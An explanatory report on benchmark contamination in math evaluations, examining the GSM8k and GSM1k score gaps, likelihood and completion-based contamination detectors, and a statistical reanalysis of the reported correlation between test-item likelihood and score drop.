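# Does a model's likelihood of generating test items predict its score drop on fresh equivalent items?

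## GSM8k, GSM1k and the finding that links them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare language models. GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a benchmark of about 8,500 grade school math word problems, and by 2024 it had become the standard test of elementary mathematical reasoning. Hugging Face, the website that hosts the data, says the problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and that a bright middle school student could solve them. Developers may train on most of the problems, but the scores they report come from a separate test set, which holds 1,319 questions according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), a study of how to correct inflated scores.

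A GSM8k score is useful as an estimate of how well a model would do on other problems of the same kind. If the model saw the test questions during training, the score may be too high. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) set out to measure by how much. Their team at Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI models, commissioned GSM1k, a new test designed to match GSM8k, and ran about sixty models on both. Many did worse on the new problems. The models whose scores dropped most also tended to assign a higher probability to the GSM8k test questions.

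### How test questions reach training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites this scale as a reason to think contamination is highly likely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens. Web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions repeat the problems. Datasets for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, may include questions and answers like those in the benchmark. Some practitioners also add test items deliberately to climb a leaderboard.

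Even a careful developer has trouble keeping test items out of training data, because new benchmarks spread quickly to other repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes a website that holds question-and-answer pairs from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The site's content is in DCLM, an open collection of web text that was used to train the model OLMo-2. Developers commonly delete any training document that shares a long run of words with a test question. Such a filter would presumably miss some copies whose formatting differs from the original, because the Gaperon team's search for MMLU questions in training datasets did.

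### Why a newly written test can expose the effect

Outsiders can rarely search for leaked test items because, as *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) notes, nobody outside the company has the training text for most released models. They can instead test a model on fresh problems that match the old ones in style and difficulty and have been kept off the web. A model that has learned to do the arithmetic should score about the same on both sets, while one that scored well partly because it had seen the old questions should score lower on the new ones.

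A newly written test of this kind is called a fresh replica, and the public benchmark it imitates is called the original test. The score gap is a model's accuracy on the original test minus its accuracy on the fresh replica, in percentage points, so a model with 80% on the original and 74% on the replica has a gap of 6 points. A model with a clearly positive gap is called overfit, whatever the cause of the gap.

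Zhang and colleagues took the design from work on image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two public image tests, and measured how far the accuracy of existing classifiers fell on them. The design works only if the new test is as hard as the original. A slightly harder test will produce a gap even for models that haven't trained on the original items, and a slightly easier one can hide a real effect.

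### How Scale AI built GSM1k

Human annotators wrote all 1,205 problems in GSM1k without help from any language model. Scale AI hired them in the United States at $20 to $25 an hour and paid them about $180,000 in total, including for checking. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems of a given difficulty and had to write a new one that took the same number of steps. The instructions forbade chatbots, paraphrases of the examples and repeated settings. Problems could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and each answer had to be a positive whole number.

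In one GSM8k item, James "writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week", and the solver has to find how many pages he writes in a year (624). In one GSM1k item, Lee "bought 6 shares of Delta stock" at $40 each and wants to make $24 on the trade, and the solver has to find the selling price per share ($44).

The annotators wrote 2,108 problems. Other annotators then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375. The remaining problems had slightly larger answers than GSM8k's, and language models do worse with larger numbers even when the problem is otherwise identical, so the team dropped another 170 to match the two distributions of answer size as closely as it could.

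GSM1k matches GSM8k less closely on steps than on answers. To count steps, the team used a program that counted the calculator marks in GSM8k's written solutions, one for each operation, but some solutions use the marks inconsistently. The annotators also aimed to match the spread of difficulty across GSM8k's training and test problems combined, whereas reported scores come from the test problems alone.

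### How well the two tests match

Zhang and colleagues ran three checks. In one, 19 people who had not written any of the problems looked at sets of five, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for identifying the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, so the new problems look little or no different to a human reader.

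Another check compared difficulty by having fourteen annotators solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8k, which Zhang and colleagues took to mean that GSM1k is comparable and perhaps slightly easier. The sample was small, though, and results varied by about one problem either way. The check makes it unlikely that GSM1k is much harder, but it could easily miss a difference of a few per cent, which is about the size of the score gaps in question.

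The remaining check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training text predates GSM8k. Each scored about the same on GSM8k and GSM1k. At least in GPT-2's case, this is weak evidence that the tests are equally hard, because its largest version solves less than 1% of either test and would do so even if GSM1k were harder.

The main results are more reassuring, because several strong models scored at least as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues still warn that the two tests are "only highly similar, but not identically distributed". As a stricter audit, Braun has proposed training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from their text alone, without using any language model. If the classifier did no better than chance, the two sets would match on every feature it can detect.

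### What the models scored

Every model received the same kind of prompt, with five worked examples from GSM8k's training problems before the question, and a program took the last number in the response as the answer. In the version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Zhang and colleagues report drops of up to 8 percentage points. A selection from their results:

| Model | GSM8k (%) | GSM1k (%) | Score gap (points) |
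|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

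Phi-2's gap differs by a tenth from the difference between its two scores because of rounding. Some of the scores look low because the scoring program marks a correct answer wrong when the model adds another number after it. When people read off the answers instead, Claude 3 Opus's scores rose to about 95% on both tests, and its gap stayed close to zero.

The largest gap belongs to Yi-6B-Chat, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Its accuracy fell eight points, from 43.7% on GSM8k, which is a relative drop of nearly a fifth on GSM1k. Gaps recur mainly in Microsoft's Phi models and the models of the French company Mistral, and to a lesser extent in several other families, including Yi and Gemma. The strongest models of 2024, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, showed little or no gap.

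With tests of this length, a model that is equally good at both and solves about half the problems will show a gap of four points or more, in either direction, about one time in twenty by chance. For a model near 90% accuracy, the equivalent gap is a little over two points. All six Phi models scored lower on GSM1k, four of them by more than chance would readily explain. Nine of the ten Mistral models also scored lower, but only Mistral Medium's gap passes the usual significance threshold on its own. (Zhang and colleagues call their significance test two-tailed, but the p-values in their results table are one-tailed, and so half as large, which makes some gaps look more significant than they are.) The case against the Mistral family therefore depends on how many of its models scored lower. That is decent evidence, although the models all answered the same two sets of questions, and a quirk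 in either set could have pushed several gaps the same way.

The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. With a different format and worked examples from outside GSM8k, the gap shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 4.4 points to slightly below zero for Phi-3 Medium (128k). Zhang and colleagues found that broadly the same families appeared overfit under both prompts, so their results are a better guide to which families are overfit than to the exact gap of any one model.

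### The link with likelihood

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "twice a", for example, "week" gets a high probability and "giraffe" a very low one. To calculate the model's likelihood of generating a test item, researchers don't need the model to write anything; they feed it the item's text and multiply the probabilities it gave to each actual next token. Training raises the probability of the texts a model trains on, so an unusually high likelihood may mean that the item was in the training data, but it may also mean only that the text is easy to predict.

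Zhang and colleagues computed each model's average likelihood of generating GSM8k's test questions, adjusted for length, and compared it with the model's score gap between GSM8k and GSM1k. Models that assigned the GSM8k questions a higher likelihood tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the correlation was moderate (reported as 0.36), and some models were far from the trend.

### The age of the results and the release of GSM1k

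These models date from 2024. Zhang and colleagues queried the commercial ones between April and July of that year, and the companies behind them have since released much stronger models. Even then, grade school arithmetic was close to solved. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people read the answers from the models' responses, the top models solved between 95% and 97% of GSM1k before Scale retired the leaderboard in January 2025.

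Scale AI at first published only 50 of the problems, so that GSM1k would not leak as GSM8k had. It promised to release the rest under the MIT licence once three open models of separate origin reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came sooner. The test is now public in Scale AI's *gsm1k* repository on Hugging Face, in a file from about March 2025, but the licence field is empty, and Braun treats the problems as "not redistributable at all". GSM1k may also be contaminated for models that trained on web text after the release, so a small gap between their GSM8k and GSM1k scores is only weak evidence against contamination.

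GSM8k still shows signs of leakage in later models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination check on four small open models, among them Qwen3-4B and Falcon3-3B-Instruct. The check measures the share of items on which a model becomes less confident after seeing other items from the same dataset, which is a sign of leakage because such examples normally help with unfamiliar material. The share was 21% to 78% on GSM8k and less than 10% on two comparison datasets. The check does not measure a score gap, so it does not show how much any leakage raised the models' scores.

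### Two open questions

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, treats the relation between likelihood and score gap as an association that does not separate contamination from other explanations. Some models may have stored particular test questions, which is called item memorization. Others may have trained on large amounts of similar material, or their developers may have picked the version that did best on GSM8k. These are forms of benchmark-format tuning, which requires no leaked questions. Either memorization or tuning could plausibly make GSM8k's text more likely and its problems easier.

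The other question is why Phi-2, one of the overfit models, scored only 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. It still solved half of the GSM1k problems, which it could not have seen. If its GSM8k score had come mostly from leaked answers, its score should have fallen much further on GSM1k.

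## How the likelihood of a test item is measured, and what else raises it

To turn a model's token probabilities into a score for a whole test item, Zhang and colleagues add up the logarithms of the probabilities and divide by the length of the text. The result is the per-character log-likelihood:

(1/c) Σ log p(x_i | x_<i)

Here x_i is a token of the item, x_<i is all the tokens before it, and c is the number of characters in the item. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities but avoids extremely small numbers. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more likely text. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores over GSM8k's test set to get one number per model, which they used as a proxy for whether the items had been in the model's training data.

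Suppose a model reads the invented item "Ana has 5 pens." as five tokens, with these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.01 | −4.605 |
| has | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −2.303 |
| pens | 0.05 | −2.996 |
| . | 0.50 | −0.693 |

The logarithms add up to −11.513, which corresponds to a probability of one in 100,000 for the whole sentence. The sentence has 15 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, so its per-character log-likelihood is −0.768.

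Dividing by characters makes scores comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Another model might split "Ana" into "An" and "a", and "pens" into "pen" and "s", so that it needs seven tokens for the sentence but gives it the same total probability, one in 100,000. Its average score per token would be −1.64, against −2.30 for the five-token model, so the sentence would seem much more likely under that model, even though the two models' scores per character would be equal.

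Small differences in the score mean large differences in probability. On a 200-character problem, an extra 0.01 per character adds up to 2, which makes the text about seven times as probable.

### Whether the score includes the worked solution

GSM8k pairs every question with a written solution. Zhang and colleagues say they measured the probability of "an example from the GSM8k test set", which could mean the question alone or the question followed by its solution. The instructions published with their code, Scale AI's *gsm1k_eval*, include commands for measuring accuracy but not likelihood, so they don't show which one was meant.

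GSM8k's solutions use an unusual notation. Each calculation appears a second time inside double angle brackets, and the final answer follows four hash signs. Training on GSM8k's public training problems is legitimate, but it leads a model to assign a higher likelihood to any solution in this notation, including solutions it has never seen. Arithmetic skill also raises the likelihood, because a model that can multiply will give "48" a high probability after "16*3=".

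Braun warns of a similar problem with detectors that use a model's internal activations. If the text includes the answer, the detector can pick up how well the model solves the item. Contamination is supposed to explain why a model does unusually well on the original items, so a detector that responds to that success adds no independent evidence of contamination. Braun therefore uses activations from before the answer begins.

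Mathematical skill helps a model predict a question less than it helps it predict a solution. A model can't use that skill to work out that the letter writer in GSM8k's example is called James, or that his letters are three pages long. A high likelihood for the question alone would therefore be better evidence that the model memorized the item, although measuring only the question could miss a leak of solutions alone.

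### What else raises the score

Training raises the probability of the training texts, but usually only slightly. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) report that after about 12 passes over its training data, GPT-2's average loss (the negative log-likelihood) was only about 10% lower on that data than on unseen text. They also found passages that GPT-2 had memorized word for word, but these were exceptional. Differences between models can easily obscure an effect this small.

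One such difference is overall quality, since a better language model predicts nearly all English text better, including the stock phrases of word problems. A model trained on more mathematics will also predict GSM8k better, even if none of that mathematics came from the test. Familiarity with GSM8k's style helps further, and many developers supply it on purpose. For example, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) notes that the developers of OLMo 2, an open model family, included GSM8k's training problems in the later stages of training.

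Chat tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, also changes the probabilities a model gives to plain text, sometimes by a large amount. The lowest and highest scores in Zhang and colleagues' study belong to two versions of the same model, Mixtral-8x22B, one from before chat tuning and one from after.

Differences in raw likelihood between models reflect all these influences as well as memorization of the items. Averaging over more than a thousand items removes most of the random noise, but it can't remove influences that shift every item's likelihood in the same direction.

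### Comparing the likelihood with a baseline

A calibrated likelihood compares the raw score with an estimate of how likely the text would be even if the model had not trained on it. Carlini and colleagues used another language model to make this estimate. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, then looked for passages that were far more likely under GPT-2 than under the other model. Such passages may come from GPT-2's training data, since text that is merely easy to predict would probably be likely under both models. Using several variants of the method, they picked out 1,800 candidates, of which more than 600 were exact copies of training text.

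A compression program such as zlib can take the place of the other model. It shrinks repetitive text more than varied text, so dividing the log-likelihood by the compressed length corrects for passages that are likely only because they repeat themselves. *RECALL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares this score with several others, including Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K per cent of tokens. Text that a model hasn't seen nearly always contains a few words that the model gives a low probability, and memorizing the text raises the probability of those words. In the sentence about Ana, the least likely 40% of the tokens are "Ana" and "pens", and their average is −3.80. Audits usually set K between 5 and 20 and score longer texts.

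These corrections help show which of many texts a single model has memorized, but they are of limited use for comparing many models on the same test, as Zhang and colleagues did. GSM8k's compressed length is the same for every model, and so is its likelihood under a fixed comparison model. Subtracting the same number from every model's score leaves the differences between models unchanged, and dividing each item's score by its compressed length only gives some items more weight than others. A comparison model would help if each audited model had its own, such as a sibling trained without the suspect items, but outsiders rarely have one. Min-K% varies from model to model, but a better model also assigns higher probabilities to unusual words.

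Fresh items that match the original ones solve this problem, because each model then supplies its own baseline. Consider two invented models with equal likelihoods on GSM8k:

| Model | GSM8k, per character | GSM1k, per character | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| B | −0.50 | −0.52 | 0.02 |

The raw score on GSM8k doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B. Model A assigns the same likelihood to original and fresh problems of this kind, as a good model that had never seen the test would. Model B assigns a higher likelihood to the originals. Over 200 characters, the difference in log-likelihood adds up to 4, which makes a typical original problem about 55 times as probable under Model B as a fresh one of the same length.

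Zhang and colleagues report likelihoods only for GSM8k, so the correlation they found with the score gap uses the raw likelihood. GSM1k is now public, so anyone can calculate its likelihood under a model that exposes its token probabilities. Models from 2024 are the best ones to test, because later models may have trained on GSM1k as well.

A positive difference could also arise because different people wrote the two tests at different times, and one group's prose may be slightly easier for a model to predict. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B cannot have trained on GSM8k, so any difference they show must come from the texts themselves. Researchers could subtract that difference from those of newer models. Even then, a model with a positive difference may not have seen any test items, because it could have learned the writers' style from GSM8k's training problems.

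### Whether a simple classifier can tell the tests apart

The classifier that Braun has proposed for telling GSM8k and GSM1k apart would address the question of style directly. It works with features that carry no sign of what the audited model has memorized:

- short sequences of characters
- surface counts, such as length, word variety, and the shares of digits and punctuation
- the model's initial numerical code for each token, before any further processing
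- likelihoods under a separate model that has not trained on the items

If the classifier did clearly better than chance, every comparison between the two tests would need a caveat, and the classifier's weights would show which features it relied on.

Braun designed this check for GSM8k and GSM1k but has not run it on them. It gave sensible results on other pairs of text collections. It could not separate the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, with accuracy between 49% and 52%. On WikiMIA, a collection of older and newer Wikipedia passages, its accuracy was about 86%.

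People who tried to pick out the GSM1k problem did little better than chance, but a classifier can use regularities too slight for a reader to notice. Likelihood is also more sensitive to such regularities than accuracy is. Consistent differences in punctuation or names could shift the likelihood of every GSM1k problem without making the problems any harder.

### Completing a problem from its opening

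A related test gives the model the first part of a problem and checks whether it writes the rest. The model outputs its most probable token at every step, so it reproduces the original only if every remaining token ranks first. This is an all-or-nothing form of the likelihood measurement. It needs only the model's output, so it also works for models whose probabilities aren't available.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used the test to explain odd results with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Several research groups had improved models' math scores with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Some had found that even random or incorrect rewards helped. These gains appeared mostly in Qwen2.5 models on well-known benchmarks such as MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and seldom in other models such as Llama.

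*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. It did this for almost no problems published after its training. The study concluded that findings based on contaminated benchmarks may be unreliable for Qwen2.5, and introduced a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty.

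Anand then measured how often the completion test goes wrong, using seven open models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Four of the models could not have seen any of these problems. The other three may have seen some from 2025, so Anand also reports results for 2026 alone. The test flagged a problem if the model's continuation was identical to the original ending or, under a looser rule, overlapped heavily with it.

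Models triggered flags much more often when there was little text left to complete. Under the looser rule, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct triggered a flag on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25. Across the four model families, between about half and three quarters of each model's flags came from the short endings. Many of these endings are easy to guess because the opening determines them, as when the last words restate a quantity that the problem has already defined. Stock phrases shared by many problems explained only 21% of the flags, less than the 30% Anand had predicted before running the experiment.

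The same error can occur with GSM8k problems. The one about James has 20 words, and the first 60% ends with "twice a week". The remaining eight words are "How many pages does he write a year?" A model could produce something close to that ending without having seen the problem.

On the AIME problems, the test produced no false positives when it required an exact match and showed the models 40% or 60% of the text. At 80%, it wrongly flagged 8.6% of cases overall and 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is often all that remains after the first 80%. The 54.6% result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B used exact matches and a 60% opening, so this kind of error can't explain it.

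Anand also tried a form of calibration, keeping a flag only if models from other families typically failed to complete the same problem. When models were given the first 60% of each problem, this cut the share of MATH-500 flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4%. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, between 0.6% and 1.6% stayed flagged. Models from any family can guess an easy ending, so the remaining flags are much better evidence that Qwen2.5 in particular had seen the problems.

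The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it reproduced only 2.6% of the endings exactly, compared with 54.6% for the original model. It may still benefit somewhat from the leaked problems after losing the ability to reproduce them, though Anand doesn't claim to have proved this. Failing to complete an item is therefore weak evidence that a model has never seen it.

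### How often the detectors are right

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a model was trained on a particular text. Researchers usually report how well a method does this as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

Xie and colleagues tested the main scores on two collections. WikiMIA takes its training texts from older Wikipedia articles and its unseen texts from newer ones, while MIMIR takes both kinds from the same parts of the Pile and makes them as similar as possible. They also tested their own method, ReCaLL, which measures how much a text's log-likelihood changes when the model first reads some unseen text. These are their results for Pythia-6.9B, a model with public training data:

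| Score | WikiMIA, short passages (AUC, %) | MIMIR, average (AUC, %) | MIMIR, mathematics (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 63.6 | 54.4 | 48.5 |
| Comparison with another model | 63.7 | 57.2 | 51.6 |
| Comparison with compressed length | 64.1 | 54.3 | 48.1 |
| Min-K% | 66.3 | 55.0 | 49.7 |
| ReCaLL | 91.6 | 55.8 | 50.8 |

The good results in the WikiMIA column may not reflect memorization, because a detector can do well there by recognizing newer topics. Braun's classifier could separate the same kind of passages without any information about what a model had memorized. On the better-matched texts most of the advantage disappears, and on mathematics, the subject closest to GSM8k, no score does noticeably better than guessing.

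Test items deliberately added to a model's training data have proved just as hard to detect. Braun reproduces results for a model whose makers added one benchmark once and another twice. Raw likelihood, Min-K%, and the comparisons of likelihood with the text's compressed length and with a smaller model's likelihood all gave AUCs between 46% and 50%.

Weak signals from single items can add up over a whole benchmark, and newer methods try to exploit this. Zarzecki and colleagues tested three of them on 25 models:

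- LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood scores and tests whether the suspect items look more familiar to the model than a set of unseen items.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does much the same, but has a language model write the unseen items.
- CoDeC measures the share of items that become less likely when the model first reads another item from the same dataset.

Of the 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct. A rule that always answered "not trained" would have been right at least 214 times, because in most cases the model had not trained on the data.

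The OLMo 2 results are directly relevant to GSM8k, because the model's developers trained it on the GSM8k training problems and excluded the test problems. LLM Dataset Inference correctly identified this for all three sizes of the model. But it gave the same pattern of results for MMLU and for DROP, a reading test, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the method was responding to differences between the training and test questions of each benchmark. If so, its correct result on GSM8k may have been luck.

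CoDeC wrongly reported that two of the three OLMo 2 models had trained on the GSM8k test problems, and it missed the training problems for two of them. This weakens the evidence in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* that GSM8k has leaked into later models, which relies on the same kind of measurement. Zarzecki and colleagues count a share above 80% as a detection and one below 60% as a negative, and the highest share in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* was 78%. Even a high share might reflect only legitimate training on GSM8k's training problems.

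In Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, a language model with only 2,000 texts to learn from wrote substitutes so unconvincing that a classifier could recognize them from the text alone. The method got 23 of 32 results right with much larger collections, but only 12 of 32 with 2,000 texts, which is more than GSM8k's test set contains.

A detector that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the benchmark may be clean or the detector too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leak that an audit is likely to notice:

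smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e √m)

Here e is the average difference between the scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations, and m is the number of items. The constant 2.486 corresponds to an 80% chance of catching the leak and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The formula implies that about 55% of GSM8k's test items would have to leak before the audit was likely to detect it. This assumes an AUC of 55%, typical of the MIMIR results, which corresponds to an e of about 0.18 if the scores follow a bell curve. The audit compares GSM8k's 1,319 test items with GSM1k's 1,205, but m is only about 630 because both averages are uncertain. The true share may be higher, since Shihab and colleagues found the formula too optimistic in all nine of their valid comparisons, though these involved much smaller samples.

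Heavier exposure is easier to detect. When Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension items, e rose to about 1, which would lower the smallest detectable share of GSM8k to roughly 10%. Training on the answers alone left no measurable trace, so leaked solutions could in principle raise a model's score without measurably changing its likelihoods.

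## How strong the correlation is

Zhang and colleagues reported different figures for the correlation between likelihood and score gap in the first version of their paper, published at the start of May 2024, and in the final conference version, published on 22 November.

| | May 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.28 | 0.29 |
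| Pearson's r² | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Rise in per-character log-likelihood for each point of score gap | 0.0079 | 0.012 |
| Largest score gap (points) | 13.4 | 8.0 |

### What the coefficients mean

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings of the same models. Consider five invented models:

| Model | Rank by likelihood | Rank by score gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 |
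| E | 5 | 3 |

The ranks differ by 1 for four of the models and by 2 for Model E, so the squared differences add up to 8. Spearman's correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.6. Identical rankings would give 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0.

Kendall's τ compares how two rankings order each pair of models. Five models form ten pairs. Here, seven pairs are in the same order in both rankings and three aren't, so τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Kendall's τ is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation for the same data.

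Pearson's r uses the values themselves instead of their ranks. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit on the other explains. Zhang and colleagues consider r less suitable here because the relationship doesn't look linear.

A Kendall's τ of 0.29 means that if we pick two of the models at random, the one with the higher likelihood of generating the test items has the larger score gap about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

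### What changed between May and November

The best-documented change is the output limit. In May, Zhang and colleagues used their test software's default setting, which stopped each response after 256 tokens, and a response that stops halfway will usually count as wrong. They raised the limit to 1,000 after noticing that some models reached it before finishing their working.

Most score gaps shrank. For the 42 open models (those with publicly downloadable weights) that appear in both versions, the average gap fell from 4.1 points to 2.6. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a version of Mistral 7B trained further on mathematics, had the largest gap in May. Its accuracy rose by 8 points on GSM8k and 14 on GSM1k, which cut its gap from 13.4 points to 7.2.

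The longer limit probably isn't the whole explanation. Mixtral-8x22B gained 7 points on GSM1k but lost a fraction of a point on GSM8k, which is odd if the only change was more room to write. Thirteen closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's own service, appear in both versions. Twelve of them have the same GSM8k score in May and November, to a tenth of a point, but a different GSM1k score. Mistral Small's GSM1k score, for example, rose by 5 points.

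This pattern would make sense if the GSM1k questions had also changed. The May version of the paper gives the test's size as 1,250 problems and the November version as 1,205, although the difference could be a typo. In November, Zhang and colleagues also added a note that some of the sample problems they had printed earlier came from "a nonfinal version of GSM1k". They don't say whether the May scores used any of those problems.

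The results table also shrank from 69 models to 63, with fourteen removed and eight added. Several of the removed models had shown large gaps in May, including DeepSeek's 67B model (9.3 points) and Falcon-180B (6.5).

The rank correlations hardly changed after all these revisions. That is mildly reassuring, because the link doesn't depend on the large gaps in the May results. But the two versions share most of their models and all or nearly all of their questions, so they aren't independent findings.

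### Whether 0.36 is the correlation or its square

Zhang and colleagues report "Spearman's r^2=0.36" in their abstract. If 0.36 is the squared correlation, the correlation is 0.6, which is fairly strong. In the analysis, they call 0.36 the rank correlation, which would be much weaker, but a paragraph later they call it r² again. The May version has the same inconsistency with 0.32.

The p-value can help to settle this. It is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if likelihood and score gap were unrelated, and it depends on the correlation r and the number of models n. The usual test first calculates

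t = r √((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

and then looks up the p-value for that t. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many models they used, but with p = 0.03 we can work backwards to the number:

| Version | If the figure is the correlation | If the figure is its square |
|---|---|---|
| May | 0.32, about 46 models | 0.57, about 15 models |
| November | 0.36, about 37 models | 0.60, about 13 models |

The November results table contains 47 open models, and the likelihood figure adds the two Llemma models, for a total of 49 candidates. Zhang and colleagues could plausibly have computed the correlation from 37 of them. If they had used only 13, they would have left out nearly three quarters of the available models, and the five they single out as outliers would have made up more than a third of the sample.

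The reported Kendall's τ of 0.29 also fits a Spearman correlation of 0.36 better than one of 0.6. In roughly normally distributed data, a Spearman correlation of 0.36 usually comes with a τ of about 0.24, and a correlation of 0.6 with a τ of about 0.42.

Pearson's r² is less helpful for choosing between the two readings. The November value of 0.26 corresponds to an r of 0.51, which is closer to the higher reading (0.6) than the lower one (0.36). The May value corresponds to an r of 0.39, which is closer to the lower reading (0.32) than the higher one (0.57). The November figure doesn't rule out the lower reading, because a few models with extreme values can make Pearson's r much higher than the rank correlation.

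The evidence strongly suggests that 0.36 is the correlation rather than its square. If so, likelihood accounts for about 13% of the variance in the score-gap ranks (0.36 squared), not the 36% that the abstract implies. On their conference poster, Zhang and colleagues dropped the Spearman figure, quoted the other two coefficients and called the link a "moderate correlation".

With 37 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.36 runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.6. The data are therefore compatible with almost no link and also with a fairly strong one. (This assumes that the p-value is two-tailed. If it is one-tailed, like those in the results table, the number of models drops to about 28 and the interval includes zero.)

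### How much score gap a higher likelihood predicts

Zhang and colleagues report that each extra point of score gap goes with an increase of 0.012 in the per-character log-likelihood. This slope can't be inverted to predict the gap from the likelihood. Inverting it gives about 8 points of gap (0.1/0.012) for an increase of 0.1 in log-likelihood, which is too high by a factor of about four.

The mistake is to treat the fitted line as if it worked in both directions. Zhang and colleagues put the score gap on the horizontal axis and the likelihood on the vertical axis, so their line gives the average likelihood of models with a given gap. Anyone who wants to predict the gap from the likelihood needs a different line, which gives the average gap of models with a given likelihood. The two lines would coincide only if every model lay exactly on them. Otherwise their slopes obey a simple rule:

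(slope of likelihood on gap) × (slope of gap on likelihood) = r²

With the November figures, the predicted gap grows by about 2 points for each 0.1 increase in log-likelihood per character (0.26/0.012, or about 22 points per unit). The May figures give nearly the same result, 1.9 points for each 0.1 (0.15/0.0079), although the naive calculation (1/0.0079) would have given 13.

A difference of 0.1 in log-likelihood per character is large, since it makes a 200-character problem nearly 500 million times as probable. Two models whose log-likelihoods on GSM8k differ by this much would have score gaps that differ by only 2 points on average.

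Likelihood also poorly predicts the score gap of any single model. Across the 47 open models in the November table, the gaps have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the models in the correlation are similar to these, knowing a model's likelihood of generating the test items reduces the typical error in predicting its gap from 2.3 points to about 2.0.

### How noisy the score gap is

The correlation is weak partly because the score gap is measured imprecisely. Sampling error in the choice of questions gives the gap a standard error of about 2 points for a model that solves half the problems and about 1 point for one that solves 93%, while most gaps are between −1 and 6 points.

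The prompt adds more noise. With the alternative prompt that Zhang and colleagues also tried, which has a different format and no GSM8k examples, some gaps barely moved and others changed completely:

| Model | May, standard prompt | November, standard prompt | November, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 13.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 7.3 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
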